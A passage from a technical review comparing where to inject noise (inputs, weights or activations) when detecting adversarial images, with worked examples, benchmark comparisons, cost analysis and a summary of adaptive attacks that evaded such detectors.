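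Averaging works because the attacker's change affects the features differently at each shift. If these effects are nearly uncorrelated, averaging N copies reduces their typical size by a factor of about √N, so the nine copies at d = 1 reduce it to about a third. Lao and colleagues applied the method to a CIFAR-10 network that had already been adversarially trained. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 48.2% to 56.1%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 85%. A detector would measure the differences between the copies, which averaging discards.

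## What does the place of the noise change mathematically?

Noise on the input, the weights or the activations randomly changes the values computed inside the network. Where the noise is added determines which directions this change can take and how large it is for a given image. A single hidden layer is enough to show both effects.

### The three cases at one layer

Let a be the list of activations that a hidden layer computes from an input x. The next unit uses them to compute a score s = w·a + b, where w is its list of weights and b is its offset. In each case below, the noise consists of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ.

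Noise ε added to the input passes through the earlier layers before it reaches the activations a. If ε is small, the activations become approximately a + Jε, where J is the Jacobian of those layers, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. The activations can therefore move only in directions that a small change to the input would produce.

Noise η on the activations gives a + η. It doesn't pass through any earlier layers, so it reaches every direction equally.

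Noise δ on the weights changes the score to (w + δ)·a + b, a shift of δ·a. Each activation multiplies the noise on its own weight, so the shift has variance σ²‖a‖². Every unit in the next layer has its own weights, so the units' shifts are independent, each with this variance.

| Place of the noise | New score | Variance of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | w·(a + Jε) + b | σ²‖Jᵀw‖² |
| Activations | w·(a + η) + b | σ²‖w‖² |
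| Weights | (w + δ)·a + b | σ²‖a‖² |

The size of the noise in the score depends on the weights when the noise is added to activations, and on the activations, which unlike the weights differ from image to image, when it is added to weights. In all three cases, the label flips with probability Φ(−|s|/d), where d is the square root of the variance in the table.

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) uses the weight-noise formula in training to replace noise on the weights with equivalent noise on the next layer's weighted sums. For one image and one fully connected layer, the two kinds of noise are statistically identical. In a convolutional layer, the equivalence is only approximate because the same weights apply at every position in the image, so changing one weight shifts many activations together.

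### A worked example

An example network has two inputs and three hidden units that compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, each followed by a ReLU. The output weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the offset is 1. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other.

For the input (2, 1), the hidden values are (2, 1, 3) and the score is 2 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 1. Raising x₁ by 0.5 changes the hidden values to (2.5, 1, 3.5), but the score is still 1. As long as the ReLUs stay active, the third hidden value equals the sum of the first two and the output weights cancel them, so input noise doesn't change the score.

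This relationship does not hold for activation noise. With σ = 0.5, activation noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87 and flips the label 12% of the time. Noise with the same σ on the output weights gives a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(4 + 1 + 9) ≈ 1.87 and flips the label 30% of the time.

The input (20, 10) also has a score of 1, but its hidden values are ten times larger.

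| Input | Hidden values | Score | Flips, input noise | Flips, activation noise | Flips, output-weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| (20, 10) | (20, 10, 30) | 1 | 0% | 12% | 48% |

Using the same σ in different places is arbitrary, because a pixel, an activation and a weight have different scales. It might be fairer to reduce the weight noise until it also flips the first input 12% of the time, which takes a σ of about 0.23, but it would still flip the second input 45% of the time. No single σ for the weight noise matches the other noise's flip rates on both inputs.

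### How much of a layer can the input reach?

The example is extreme because it has more hidden values than inputs, whereas image classifiers usually have fewer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the last hidden layer of a typical CIFAR-10 network has 512, so the input has more than enough dimensions to move the activations in every direction.

The directions in which input noise can move a layer's activations depend on J, the Jacobian from the input to that layer. *Learning to Compress* (2024) measures this with the local rank, which is the rank of J averaged over the data. The rank is the number of independent directions in which small input changes can move the activations. Directions are rarely missing entirely, so in most networks input noise reaches some directions only weakly. The paper therefore also defines a robust local rank, which counts only directions in which J stretches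 a change by more than a chosen threshold. If J multiplies changes by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, input noise with σ = 0.1 moves the activations by about 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Activation noise with σ = 1 moves them by about 1 in both.

Evidence suggests that trained networks use few directions. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which the number of dimensions needed to describe the features rose through the early layers and then fell. In the final layer, it was at least ten times smaller than the number of activations. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that a similar quantity, the effective rank, fell sharply during training, by a factor of up to 300 in the largest fully connected network.

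These measurements describe how features vary across the images in a dataset, so they only indirectly show how noise affects the features of a single image. A noisy photograph looks unlike anything in the dataset, and the noise may move the features in directions in which they never vary among clean photographs. The local rank is more relevant to detection because it describes how the features respond to small changes in any direction from a given input.

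When a ReLU's weighted sum is well below zero, the ReLU outputs zero, and small input noise doesn't change that. Noise on its outgoing weights has no effect either, because it is multiplied by zero. Activation noise added after the ReLU still changes the value, and about half the time makes it negative, which a ReLU can never output.

### Do the extra directions help a detector?

Internal noise may expose weaknesses inside the network that input noise misses, because an attack might leave the activations fragile in directions that input noise barely reaches. Earlier evidence fits this idea. In one dataset, an adversarial image lay almost exactly on the decision boundary in feature space, while its clean original was well away from it.

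On the opposing reading, fragility in directions that input noise cannot reach may be irrelevant to whether anyone has attacked the image. The attacker also has to change the input, and a small change r to the image reaches the layer as Jr, so the attacker is limited to the same directions as input noise.

The worked example supports this second reading. The network's score is 1 while all three ReLUs are active, and switching any of them off never lowers it. No input can make the score negative, so the network has no adversarial inputs. Activation noise still flips the label 12% of the time, so a detector that counted flips could wrongly flag an input as adversarial.

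A flat boundary leads to a similar conclusion under less extreme conditions. Suppose a clean input and an adversarial one share the same J and w. Each kind of noise then changes both inputs' scores by the same typical amount, so both detectors rank the two inputs by margin alone. The amount may differ between input noise and activation noise, but adjusting σ can compensate for that. Activation noise therefore adds nothing that stronger input noise couldn't provide, unless Jᵀw is zero, as in the example.

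The first reading therefore depends on curvature. J and w must differ between clean and adversarial inputs in a way that makes the adversarial inputs more fragile in directions that input noise perturbs only weakly. This is mathematically possible, but there is no general mathematical reason to expect it.

The number of dimensions also affects how large a change must be to flip the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered boundaries that are flat or gently curved. In d dimensions, a change in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary to flip the label. An attacker who can choose the best change within a random m-dimensional subspace needs one about √(d/m) times that distance.

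The same geometry applies to a hidden layer. Suppose the input could move a layer of 512 activations in only 50 directions, random relative to the boundary. To cross the boundary, an attacker would then have to move the activations about √(512/50), or 3.2, times as far as the distance to the nearest boundary point. A clean image could therefore look close to the boundary under activation noise but be much farther from any boundary point the attacker could reach. The true factor is probably smaller, because training tends to make the reachable directions the ones that distinguish the classes.

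A result about language models also supports the second reading. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They proved that adding a random vector almost surely produces an internal state that no prompt can produce exactly. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many prompts, so they produce only finitely many points in a continuous space, and a random shift has zero probability of landing on one of them. Even if someone chooses the vector to match another prompt's state at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

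Mishra and colleagues conclude that successfully steering a model through its activations doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. By the same reasoning, a label that flips easily under activation noise doesn't show that a change to the image could flip it too. The proof rules out only exact matches, so a prompt might still produce activations close enough to have the same effect. But when Mishra and colleagues searched for such prompts in three language models, they found none whose activations came close to the steered ones.

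### Why large activations matter for weight noise

With weight noise, the flip rate depends on the margin divided by the activation norm ‖a‖. A clean image with unusually large activations may therefore flip often even when its margin is fairly large, and a detector would then flag it by mistake.

The same dependence could help against some high-confidence attacks. Suppose the offset is zero and an attack triples the margin by tripling every activation. With ‖a‖ = ‖w‖ = σ = 1 and an initial margin of 1, both kinds of noise flip the label 16% of the time before the attack. After the margin rises to 3, activation noise flips the label only 0.13% of the time. Weight noise still flips it 16% of the time, because its effect on the margin has also tripled.

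Real attacks can widen the margin in other ways, such as turning the activation vector towards the target class's weights without lengthening it. When Chen and colleagues reran model mutation testing, it caught fewer high-confidence images, so scaling evidently didn't protect it.

Small noise in several layers produces contributions that add up. For independent weight noise in a fully connected network, the variance of the score is approximately

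σ² Σₗ ‖gₗ‖² ‖aₗ₋₁‖²

where aₗ₋₁ is the list of activations entering layer l, and gₗ is the list of derivatives of the score with respect to that layer's weighted sums. For noise on the activations of every layer, each term is instead σ² times the squared length of the score's derivatives with respect to those activations. A layer can therefore dominate under weight noise because its inputs are large, even if the score is not especially sensitive to its outputs.

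### APEX and the case for activation noise

APEX, which Ren and colleagues published in February 2026 as a way to study trained models, defends the first reading most fully. They argue that input noise leaves much of a network's internal space unexplored and that weight noise confounds the measurement by changing the model. But independent weight noise in one fully connected layer is equivalent to noise on the next layer's weighted sums, which weakens their objection to weight noise.

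APEX adds Gaussian noise after the activation function in every layer and records the predicted class. It does this 1,000 times per image, or 100 times on ImageNet. The theory rests on a decomposition theorem for ReLU networks with inputs of limited size. For every layer l,

ãₗ(x; σ) = σvₗ + rₗ(x; σ)

where ãₗ is the noisy list of activations. The vector vₗ depends on the weights and the random draw but not on the input. The remainder rₗ does depend on the input, but its size has an upper limit that stays the same however large σ becomes.

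The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, v₁ is the noise and r₁ is the ordinary activations. In each later layer, the weights multiply both parts before the ReLU. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the part proportional to σ stays proportional to σ. A ReLU also never enlarges the difference between two inputs, which keeps the remainder within its limit.

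The logits therefore also split into a part that grows with σ and a part that depends on the input but has size at most C. Suppose that for one random draw, the first part, divided by σ, gives one class a lead of G over the others. Once σ exceeds 2C/G, that class wins whatever the input. With C = 3 and G = 0.5, this threshold is σ = 12. The winning class differs between draws, so predictions still vary from run to run, but as σ grows, their distribution approaches one that depends only on the model and the type of noise.

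A detector's noise has to stay well below this level, because very large noise removes the information about the input. The theorem doesn't establish which inputs should flip first under small noise, so Ren and colleagues studied that experimentally.

An image's escape noise is the smallest σ at which the model predicts its original class in no more than half the runs. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a typical horse image kept its label at σ = 0.2, while the label of an atypical one soon changed to bird or airplane. Across ImageNet and CIFAR-100, images with low escape noise tended to be irregular or memorised according to other measures. A detector based on escape noise would probably raise false alarms on such images. Input noise showed similar trends for individual images, so this result doesn't favour activation noise.

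In one experiment, Ren and colleagues trained networks on data in which some images had random labels. Average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, but the corresponding measures for input and weight noise showed no consistent pattern.

In the second, they removed all the original images of one CIFAR-10 class and gave its label to half the images of another class, so that two labels referred to the same kind of image. They expected noise that follows the network's internal organisation to move predictions from one of these labels to the other. Activation noise did this more as σ grew, while input and weight noise didn't. This suggests that activation noise can reveal which classes a network represents similarly. An adversarial image raises a different problem, because its true class may look nothing like the class the network assigns.

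Large noise proved useful for finding backdoors. Ren and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks on three architectures. Under strong activation noise, backdoored models predicted the attacker's target class in the vast majority of runs, while clean models spread their predictions over many classes. The effect was stronger in deeper convolutional networks and weaker in DeiT, a vision transformer, where predictions partly spread out again as the noise increased.

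With ordinary random noise on the input, the predictions also stopped depending on the image, but they didn't concentrate on the target class. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Ren and colleagues clipped noisy pixels to the valid range but not noisy activations. Once the input noise is large enough, most pixels are already black or white, so more noise changes little.

Ren and colleagues' experiments show that activation noise can reveal properties of a model that unoptimised noise elsewhere did not, and that it measures how stable an image's label is. They did not test whether APEX detects adversarial inputs, or whether activation noise separates attacked images from clean ones better than input noise does.

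### When weight noise and bias noise are nearly the same

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) treat weight and activation noise as nearly interchangeable. To detect hallucinations, the plausible but false answers of language models, they wanted to sample slightly different versions of a model without the extra work of changing its weights. They argue that adding noise to a unit's weights has a similar effect to adding noise to its bias, the offset added to its weighted sum.

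If h is the list of values entering the unit and a random number ε increases every incoming weight, the weighted sum becomes

Σⱼ (θⱼ + ε)hⱼ + γ = Σⱼ θⱼhⱼ + (γ + ε Σⱼ hⱼ)

where θⱼ are the weights and γ is the bias. The weight noise has turned into bias noise of size ε Σⱼ hⱼ.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that all the weights entering a unit receive the same random number. If each weight received an independent number, the bias noise would have a standard deviation of σ‖h‖ instead of σ|Σⱼ hⱼ|. For inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.37 instead of 0.6. For inputs of 2, 1 and −3, shared noise cancels, while independent noise still has a standard deviation of 0.37.

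The second assumption is that the sum of the inputs is about the same for every sample. Without it, the same weight noise corresponds to a different amount of bias noise for each input. In the worked example, the assumption fails because the hidden values add up to 6 for (2, 1) and 60 for (20, 10). Liu and colleagues justify it by assuming that the model is well regularised. That may be reasonable for ordinary questions to a language model, but attacks can change the size of the activations, so it isn't a safe assumption for a detector.

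Liu and colleagues make a further approximation by adding the noise to activations instead of biases. A bias acts before the nonlinearity, so a small change to it may not affect the output of a unit that is switched off, whereas noise added after the nonlinearity always changes the output. Their argument is therefore good support for using activation noise as a substitute that takes less compute in their setting, but it doesn't establish that the two are equivalent for adversarial inputs.

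Dropout can be described exactly as either activation noise or weight noise. Kingma and colleagues point out that multiplying an activation by a random factor has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by that factor. Dropout is activation noise by this report's definition, but the size of the noise grows with the activation, as it does with weight noise. In the worked example, multiplying each hidden value by its own random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 flips the prediction for the input (2, 1) 30% of the time, the same rate as noise on the output weights.

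### Neuron noise that isn't random

"Neuron noise" can also mean changes that an algorithm optimizes rather than draws at random. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses such noise to find backdoored models. It changes the model's parameters by replacing a neuron's weights w and bias b with (1 + δ)w and (1 + ξ)b, where δ and ξ are small. It chooses δ and ξ with PGD, a method normally used to attack images, to make the model perform as badly as possible on a few clean images.

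The resulting errors are spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many of them fall on the attacker's target class, because the changes activate the backdoor's shortcut. Repeated searches gave variable results, so Xu and colleagues added a step that isolates the features most likely to belong to the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, BAN classified 97.2% of models correctly on average across three architectures and flagged no clean models. BAN had to search for the change that exposed the backdoor, whereas random activation noise exposed backdoors in APEX without a search.

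### Fixed mutants and fresh noise

A detector can also reuse the same random changes for every image or draw new ones for each run. Wang and colleagues point out that a defender can prepare a set of accurate mutants in advance and reuse them, which saves time when images arrive. Some mutants need little storage. An activation-inverse mutant of their CIFAR-10 network reverses between 24 and 56 neurons, depending on the mutation rate, so the defender can recreate it from a list of those neurons.

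Preparing mutants in advance also lets a defender test each one and discard the bad ones, which is useful because individual draws can differ a good deal. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With noise set to 3% relative to the largest weight in each filter, average accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.0%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between draws. The rule that mutants must keep 90% of the original accuracy would reject many of these draws, since it requires at least 71.4%. Activation noise is drawn anew on each run, so a defender can test the noise level but not every draw.

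Reusing the same mutants across images makes their errors on those images related. If two images have activations a and a′, the same draw of independent noise on a unit's weights changes the unit's weighted sum for each image, and the two changes have covariance σ² a·a′. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so this covariance can't be negative either. In the worked example, the activations for (20, 10) are ten times those for (2, 1), so any change to the output weights that flips one input's label also flips the other's. A bad draw of noise may therefore produce false positives for a group of similar images.

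*Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) analysed the same problem in training, where all the images in a batch usually share one draw of weight noise. If each image gets independent noise, the variance of the average over N images falls as 1/N. With shared noise, the variance stops falling at a level set by the covariance between images. A defender who estimates the typical label change rate of clean images faces the same limit. Testing more images on the same few mutants eventually stops improving the estimate, and the defender then needs more mutants to improve it further.

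Drawing new weight noise for every image avoids correlated errors between images but takes a lot of computation. In an example from Kingma and colleagues, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so separate weight noise requires a million random numbers per image, while noise on the weighted sums requires only a thousand. Adding noise to the weighted sums also lets the computer process all the images together with two ordinary matrix multiplications, one for the means of the sums and one for their variances. Flipout is a compromise that randomly changes the signs of a shared weight perturbation for each image, which makes the errors nearly uncorrelated with about twice the computation of one shared draw.

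Noise can also stay fixed for part of a computation. Liu and colleagues draw one noise vector for each answer and use it for every word, so each answer comes from one consistently altered model. They also add the same vector in every selected layer, because independent noise from different layers would partly cancel. The noise accumulates through skip connections, which carry activations past a layer and add them back later. If nothing else changed the noise, the total after nine layers would be nine times the noise from one layer with a shared vector, but only about three times with independent vectors. The shared vector worked better in their tests at the same nominal noise level, but some of that advantage may come from the larger total noise.

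## Which place of noise has detected adversarial inputs best in tests?

No place of noise has consistently detected adversarial inputs best. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is in the model mutation paper, where Wang and colleagues tested weight noise against nMutant, their earlier detector that changes the image, and against the earlier detector of Feinman and colleagues, which combines dropout uncertainty with a density estimate. On CIFAR-10, weight noise did better than input changes against JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, but worse against FGSM and a black-box attack.

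### Weight noise against input changes

In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the network. Here the attacker trained a substitute network to imitate the original, attacked the substitute with FGSM, and used the resulting images against the original. The table gives the AUROC for this attack and three others, and for unaltered images that the network got wrong. Activation inverse and neuron switch, both forms of weight noise, had the highest and lowest detection rates of the four mutation operators.

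| Dataset | Inputs | Input changes | Dropout and density | Activation inverse | Neuron switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| MNIST | JSMA | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.939 | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| MNIST | Black-box | 0.940 | – | 0.979 | 0.963 |
| MNIST | Misclassified | 0.970 | – | 0.969 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.896 | 0.756 |
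| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.973 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.839 | 0.922 | 0.926 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 0.925 | – | 0.874 | 0.707 |
| CIFAR-10 | Misclassified | 0.915 | – | 0.919 | 0.833 |

Activation inverse beat input changes in six of the ten rows. Its average AUROC was 0.975 against 0.964 on MNIST, and 0.917 against 0.893 on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.007, so some of the differences, such as the 0.014 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, could be chance. The differences of about 0.1 for JSMA and 0.09 for Carlini-Wagner are too large to be chance.

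The choice of operator mattered at least as much as the choice between changing the weights and changing the input. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, activation inverse scored 0.14 higher than neuron switch, but differed from input changes by only a tenth of that. Neuron switch beat input changes in only four rows.

Both CIFAR-10 attacks on which input changes did better use FGSM, one directly and one through the substitute. Input noise might be better at catching one-step attacks, but the MNIST results don't support this, because weight noise did better there on the black-box attack. The CIFAR-10 substitute was also poor, with an accuracy below 50%, so Wang and colleagues left that attack out of their later test of detection rates.

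The three detectors probably did not face the same test. Wang and colleagues say they have no "reported baseline results" for DeepFool, which suggests that they took the baseline figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the older detectors. If so, the networks and images may have differed, and some of the attacks certainly did. Feinman and colleagues used the L₀ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits the number of changed pixels, whereas Wang and colleagues used the L₂ version. Feinman and colleagues also counted noisy images as clean, and their density estimate uses no noise, so the dropout column is a poor measure of how well activation noise detects adversarial inputs.

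The input column is also an imperfect test of input noise. Wang and colleagues designed nMutant's mutations to imitate real changes to a photograph instead of adding independent noise to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, these mutations also changed the labels of clean images in up to 24% of runs, compared with 5% for activation inverse. Weight noise may have done better on that dataset because it was milder.

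This experiment would be narrow even if it were perfectly matched. It covers only two small networks and attacks from 2018 or earlier. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran with κ = 0, so it stopped at the decision boundary. Model mutation testing did much worse on high-confidence images when Chen and colleagues reran it on larger networks.

### What each place costs

Aldahdooh and colleagues judge a detector's overhead by the time needed to train it, the extra parameters it stores and the delay it adds to each prediction. Where the noise is added affects all three, as well as how much access the defender needs.

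| | Input noise | Weight noise | Activation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Labels or scores | Permission to change the weights | Permission to change hidden layers |
| Preparation | Choose the noise size | Make and test mutants | Choose the layers and noise size |
| Storage | None | Mutants, or a list of their changes | None |
| Each extra run | Whole network | Usually the whole network | Only the layers after the first noise |

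Making mutants is by far the slowest step. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues needed 16.1 seconds to produce one activation-inverse mutant that kept enough accuracy, while running an image through it took 0.3 milliseconds. The test used about 69 mutants per image on average, so making new ones for each image would take over 18 minutes. With mutants prepared in advance, the test takes about 21 milliseconds per image.

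For m images that each need n mutants, they give the total time as

C(m) = m·n·c_f + n·c_g

where c_f is the time for one run and c_g the time to make one mutant. The two terms are equal when m = c_g/c_f, so preparation takes more than half of the total time until the detector has checked about 54,000 images. A full set of 500 mutants would take a little over two hours to make. Gaussian fuzzing on MNIST was much quicker, at 1.4 seconds per mutant.

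The average of 69 mutants probably understates how many are needed in ordinary use, where nearly all images are clean. At the most sensitive setting, if no mutant changes an image's label, the method runs 233 mutants before accepting the image as clean, which takes about 70 milliseconds. That is within the tenth of a second that Wang and colleagues report, but 233 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Several machines can run different mutants at the same time to share the work.

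Storing 500 mutants as full copies of ResNet-110, a CIFAR-10 network with 1.7 million weights, would take the defender about 3.5 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. If each mutant changes 0.5% of the weights, storing only the new values and their positions would take about 35 megabytes.

Input noise avoids this preparation but requires running the whole network on each noisy copy. nMutant needed about 47 runs per CIFAR-10 image, and the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues needs more than 2,000. A graphics processor can handle many noisy copies in one batch because they go through the same network. nMutant needs only the predicted label, so it can be used on a model that another company runs, but that company might charge for every query.

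Activation noise can require less computation per run if it enters late in the network, as in dropout uncertainty, because only the layers after the noise need to be rerun. If those layers account for a tenth of the computation, fifty noisy runs take as much computation as 5.9 ordinary runs. Adding noise in every layer, as in APEX, removes this saving. Special hardware can reduce the overhead of noise inside the network, as it did for HASI, but a detector that depends on a particular chip is harder to adopt.

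### What a fair comparison would require

None of the studies above compares activation noise with both input and weight noise on the same adversarial inputs under equal conditions. APEX covers all three places but doesn't test adversarial inputs. Detection rates from separate papers can't replace such a comparison. Aldahdooh and colleagues considered it unfair to compare published rates directly because the networks, datasets and attacks differed, so they rated each detector out of five stars on each dataset. Dropout uncertainty received four stars on MNIST (an average detection rate of 80% to 89%) and two on CIFAR-10 (50% to 69%).

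A fair test would use one trained network, one set of clean images and one set of attacked versions of them. It would add noise to the inputs, to the weights and inside the network in turn, with the same number of runs and the same statistic each time. If one detector counted label changes and another measured logits, a difference in their results could come from the statistic rather than the place of the noise. Both statistics are worth testing, since one place might be better for counting label changes and another for measuring smaller changes in the logits.

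Noise size is the hardest thing to match, because equal standard deviations aren't comparable across the three places. The tester could increase the noise at each place until accuracy on a separate set of clean images falls by the same amount, such as one percentage point. A shared upper limit on the accuracy loss isn't enough, because when mutants had to keep 90% of the original accuracy, activation inverse relabelled 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images on average and neuron switch only 0.02% at the same mutation rate.

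A comparison at one matched noise level might still favour one place by accident, since the difference between adversarial and clean images can change sharply with the size of the noise. The comparison should therefore cover several levels of accuracy loss and include how often the noise changes the labels of clean images. Two kinds of noise can reduce accuracy equally but change different numbers of labels, because noise sometimes corrects a wrong label, which offsets some of the errors it causes.

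Equal numbers of runs can take different amounts of computation, because noise on late activations requires rerunning only part of the network. A second comparison could give each place of noise the same computing time. The attacks should include high-confidence ones, and the results should include detection rates at low false positive rates. Measuring these rates takes many clean images, because at a false positive rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 produces only ten false alarms, too few to set a precise threshold. Clean images that the network misclassifies should form a separate group.

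### How a newer detector compares

The layer-inconsistency detector of Yun and colleagues needs few extra runs and no random noise. It follows from their finding that an attack's effect often grows sharply between a few layers. They measure this growth as

A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

where d_k is the average squared difference between a clean image's activations at layer k and those of its altered version. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If d is 1, 1.1, 12 and 13 at successive layers, the growth is 1.1, 10.9 and 1.1, so nearly all of it happens at one step.

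Yun and colleagues set a normal limit for each step using random crops, flips and noise. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. On average, the largest step accounted for 70% of the attacked images' total growth.

A defender can't compute A_k without the clean original, so the detector uses two other scores. For the first, small networks trained on clean images reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The score depends on the average reconstruction error and how concentrated the error is in a few layers.

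The second score is a close relative of the input-noise detectors. It changes the image slightly and runs the network again, but it uses learned changes instead of random ones. Training on clean images favours changes that move the hidden activations while leaving the output stable. For each change, the score is approximately

log( H · Δ_out / Δ_hidden )

where H is the entropy of the original class probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Δ_out measures how far the new probabilities are from complete certainty in the original class, and Δ_hidden measures how far the hidden activations moved. The detector averages the score over all the changes.

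Without division by the hidden movement, the second score's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.655 for PGD and from 0.996 to 0.500 for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Detectors that count label changes use only the output, so they may miss useful information, although random noise might not behave like the learned changes.

The detector combines the scores by ranking each one against the scores of clean images, converting the rank to a position on a standard normal curve, and adding the squares of these positions. A score higher than 97.7% of clean scores becomes 2, and one higher than 84% becomes 1, so together they give 2² + 1² = 5. Because of the squaring, unusually low scores raise the total just as unusually high ones do. This avoids having to choose between the two, which was a difficulty for PASA.

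Yun and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier detectors on CIFAR-10. Only one of the seven, the two-part test of Yu and colleagues, was based on random noise. The table gives the AUROC for some of the attacks. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and uses only the network's output scores.

| Dataset | Attack | Yu and colleagues | Layer inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
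| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.845 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.536 | over 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.726 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 0.860 | over 0.999 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.808 | 0.912 |

The ImageNet rows are the fairer comparison because the assumptions behind Yu and colleagues' test fail on CIFAR-10. The newer method is well ahead on ImageNet too, but BEYOND, which uses a large separate network to compare an image with altered copies of itself, did better on some attacks. It reached 0.993 for Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.955 for Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. The comparison included no detector based on weight noise or activation noise, so it doesn't show which of the three places of noise works best.

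Results at a fixed false positive rate are less impressive. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 5% false positives, the layer-inconsistency detector caught 99% of PGD inputs, 90% of Carlini-Wagner inputs, 89% of AutoAttack inputs and 85% of FGSM inputs. In another FGSM test at the same budget, it caught 58% at 1% false positives. Even at 50% false positives, it caught only 94% of AutoAttack inputs, so its AUROC there can be at most about 0.97. The AUROC of over 0.999 in the table must therefore come from a different set-up, although Yun and colleagues list the same budget for both.

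The detector adds 2.6 million parameters to ResNet-110, which has 1.7 million. A smaller version adds 0.4 million and reached an AUROC of 0.996 for PGD on CIFAR-100. One learned change worked about as well as four, so the network may need to run only twice per image, while most label-change detectors need dozens of runs. However, the defender needs access to the hidden layers and has to train the extra parts on clean images for each network.

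The right threshold also depends on what clean images look like. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, the detector flagged 35% of clean images with added Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on similar images brought both rates back to about 5%. Random-perturbation detectors that set their thresholds on clean images could fail in the same way when a camera or image format changes.

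## Do these detectors hold against an attacker who knows them?

These detectors mostly fail against an attacker who knows them. Independent researchers have evaded the best-known detectors based on input noise, and the one based on dropout, with attacks designed for each detector. Few people have tested detectors based on weight noise this way, so there is much less evidence about them.

### Why fixed attacks aren't enough

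An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Most of the detection rates so far come from fixed attacks, which were designed only to change the label. To get past a detector, an attacker needs an image that gets the wrong label and also passes the check. A detector that catches 99% of the images PGD produces might still miss other mislabelled images that are just as close to the original.

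*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a stricter standard. A detector is robust on a clean image x, up to a distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. A fixed attack tries only a few of those images, so testing with one can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) traces this assumption to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which Claude Shannon restated as "the enemy knows the system". According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences tested by their creators against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly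 all by 2020. *Learning to Verify* (2026), for example, tests every detector in its comparison against an attack aimed at that detector's own score.

### What averaging over the noise means

An attacker can know the distribution of the detector's noise, though not which random values the detector will draw. The attacker can then look for an image that passes the detector on average over many draws, which will probably pass on a new draw too. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

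The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so the more the results vary, the more draws the attacker needs.

Detectors also average their scores over many noisy runs, which makes the scores easier to predict. The log-odds test uses 256 runs for each type and size of noise. If the score from one run has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 256 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Averaging keeps the decision on a clean image steady, but it leaves the score almost as predictable as one with no randomness. Using fewer runs would make the score harder for an attacker to predict, but it would also make the detector less reliable.

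### What independent tests found

Hosseini and colleagues reduced the log-odds test's detection rate on CIFAR-10 from about 99% to under 3%. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented the log-odds test, Yu and colleagues' two-criterion detector, and eleven other defences. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten defences and found dropout randomisation the most effective, but an informed attacker could still evade it.

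In tests by its designers, Roth and colleagues, the log-odds test had done better, catching 71.4% of images from an informed attack with 4.5% false positives. Such results depend heavily on how good the attack is. In one comparison by Hosseini and colleagues, the log-odds test caught 88% of images from one noise-aware attack and none from another, with the same noise and false positive rate. The dropout detector caught 60% of images from the first informed attack that Carlini and Wagner tried, but a better attack evaded it 98% of the time.

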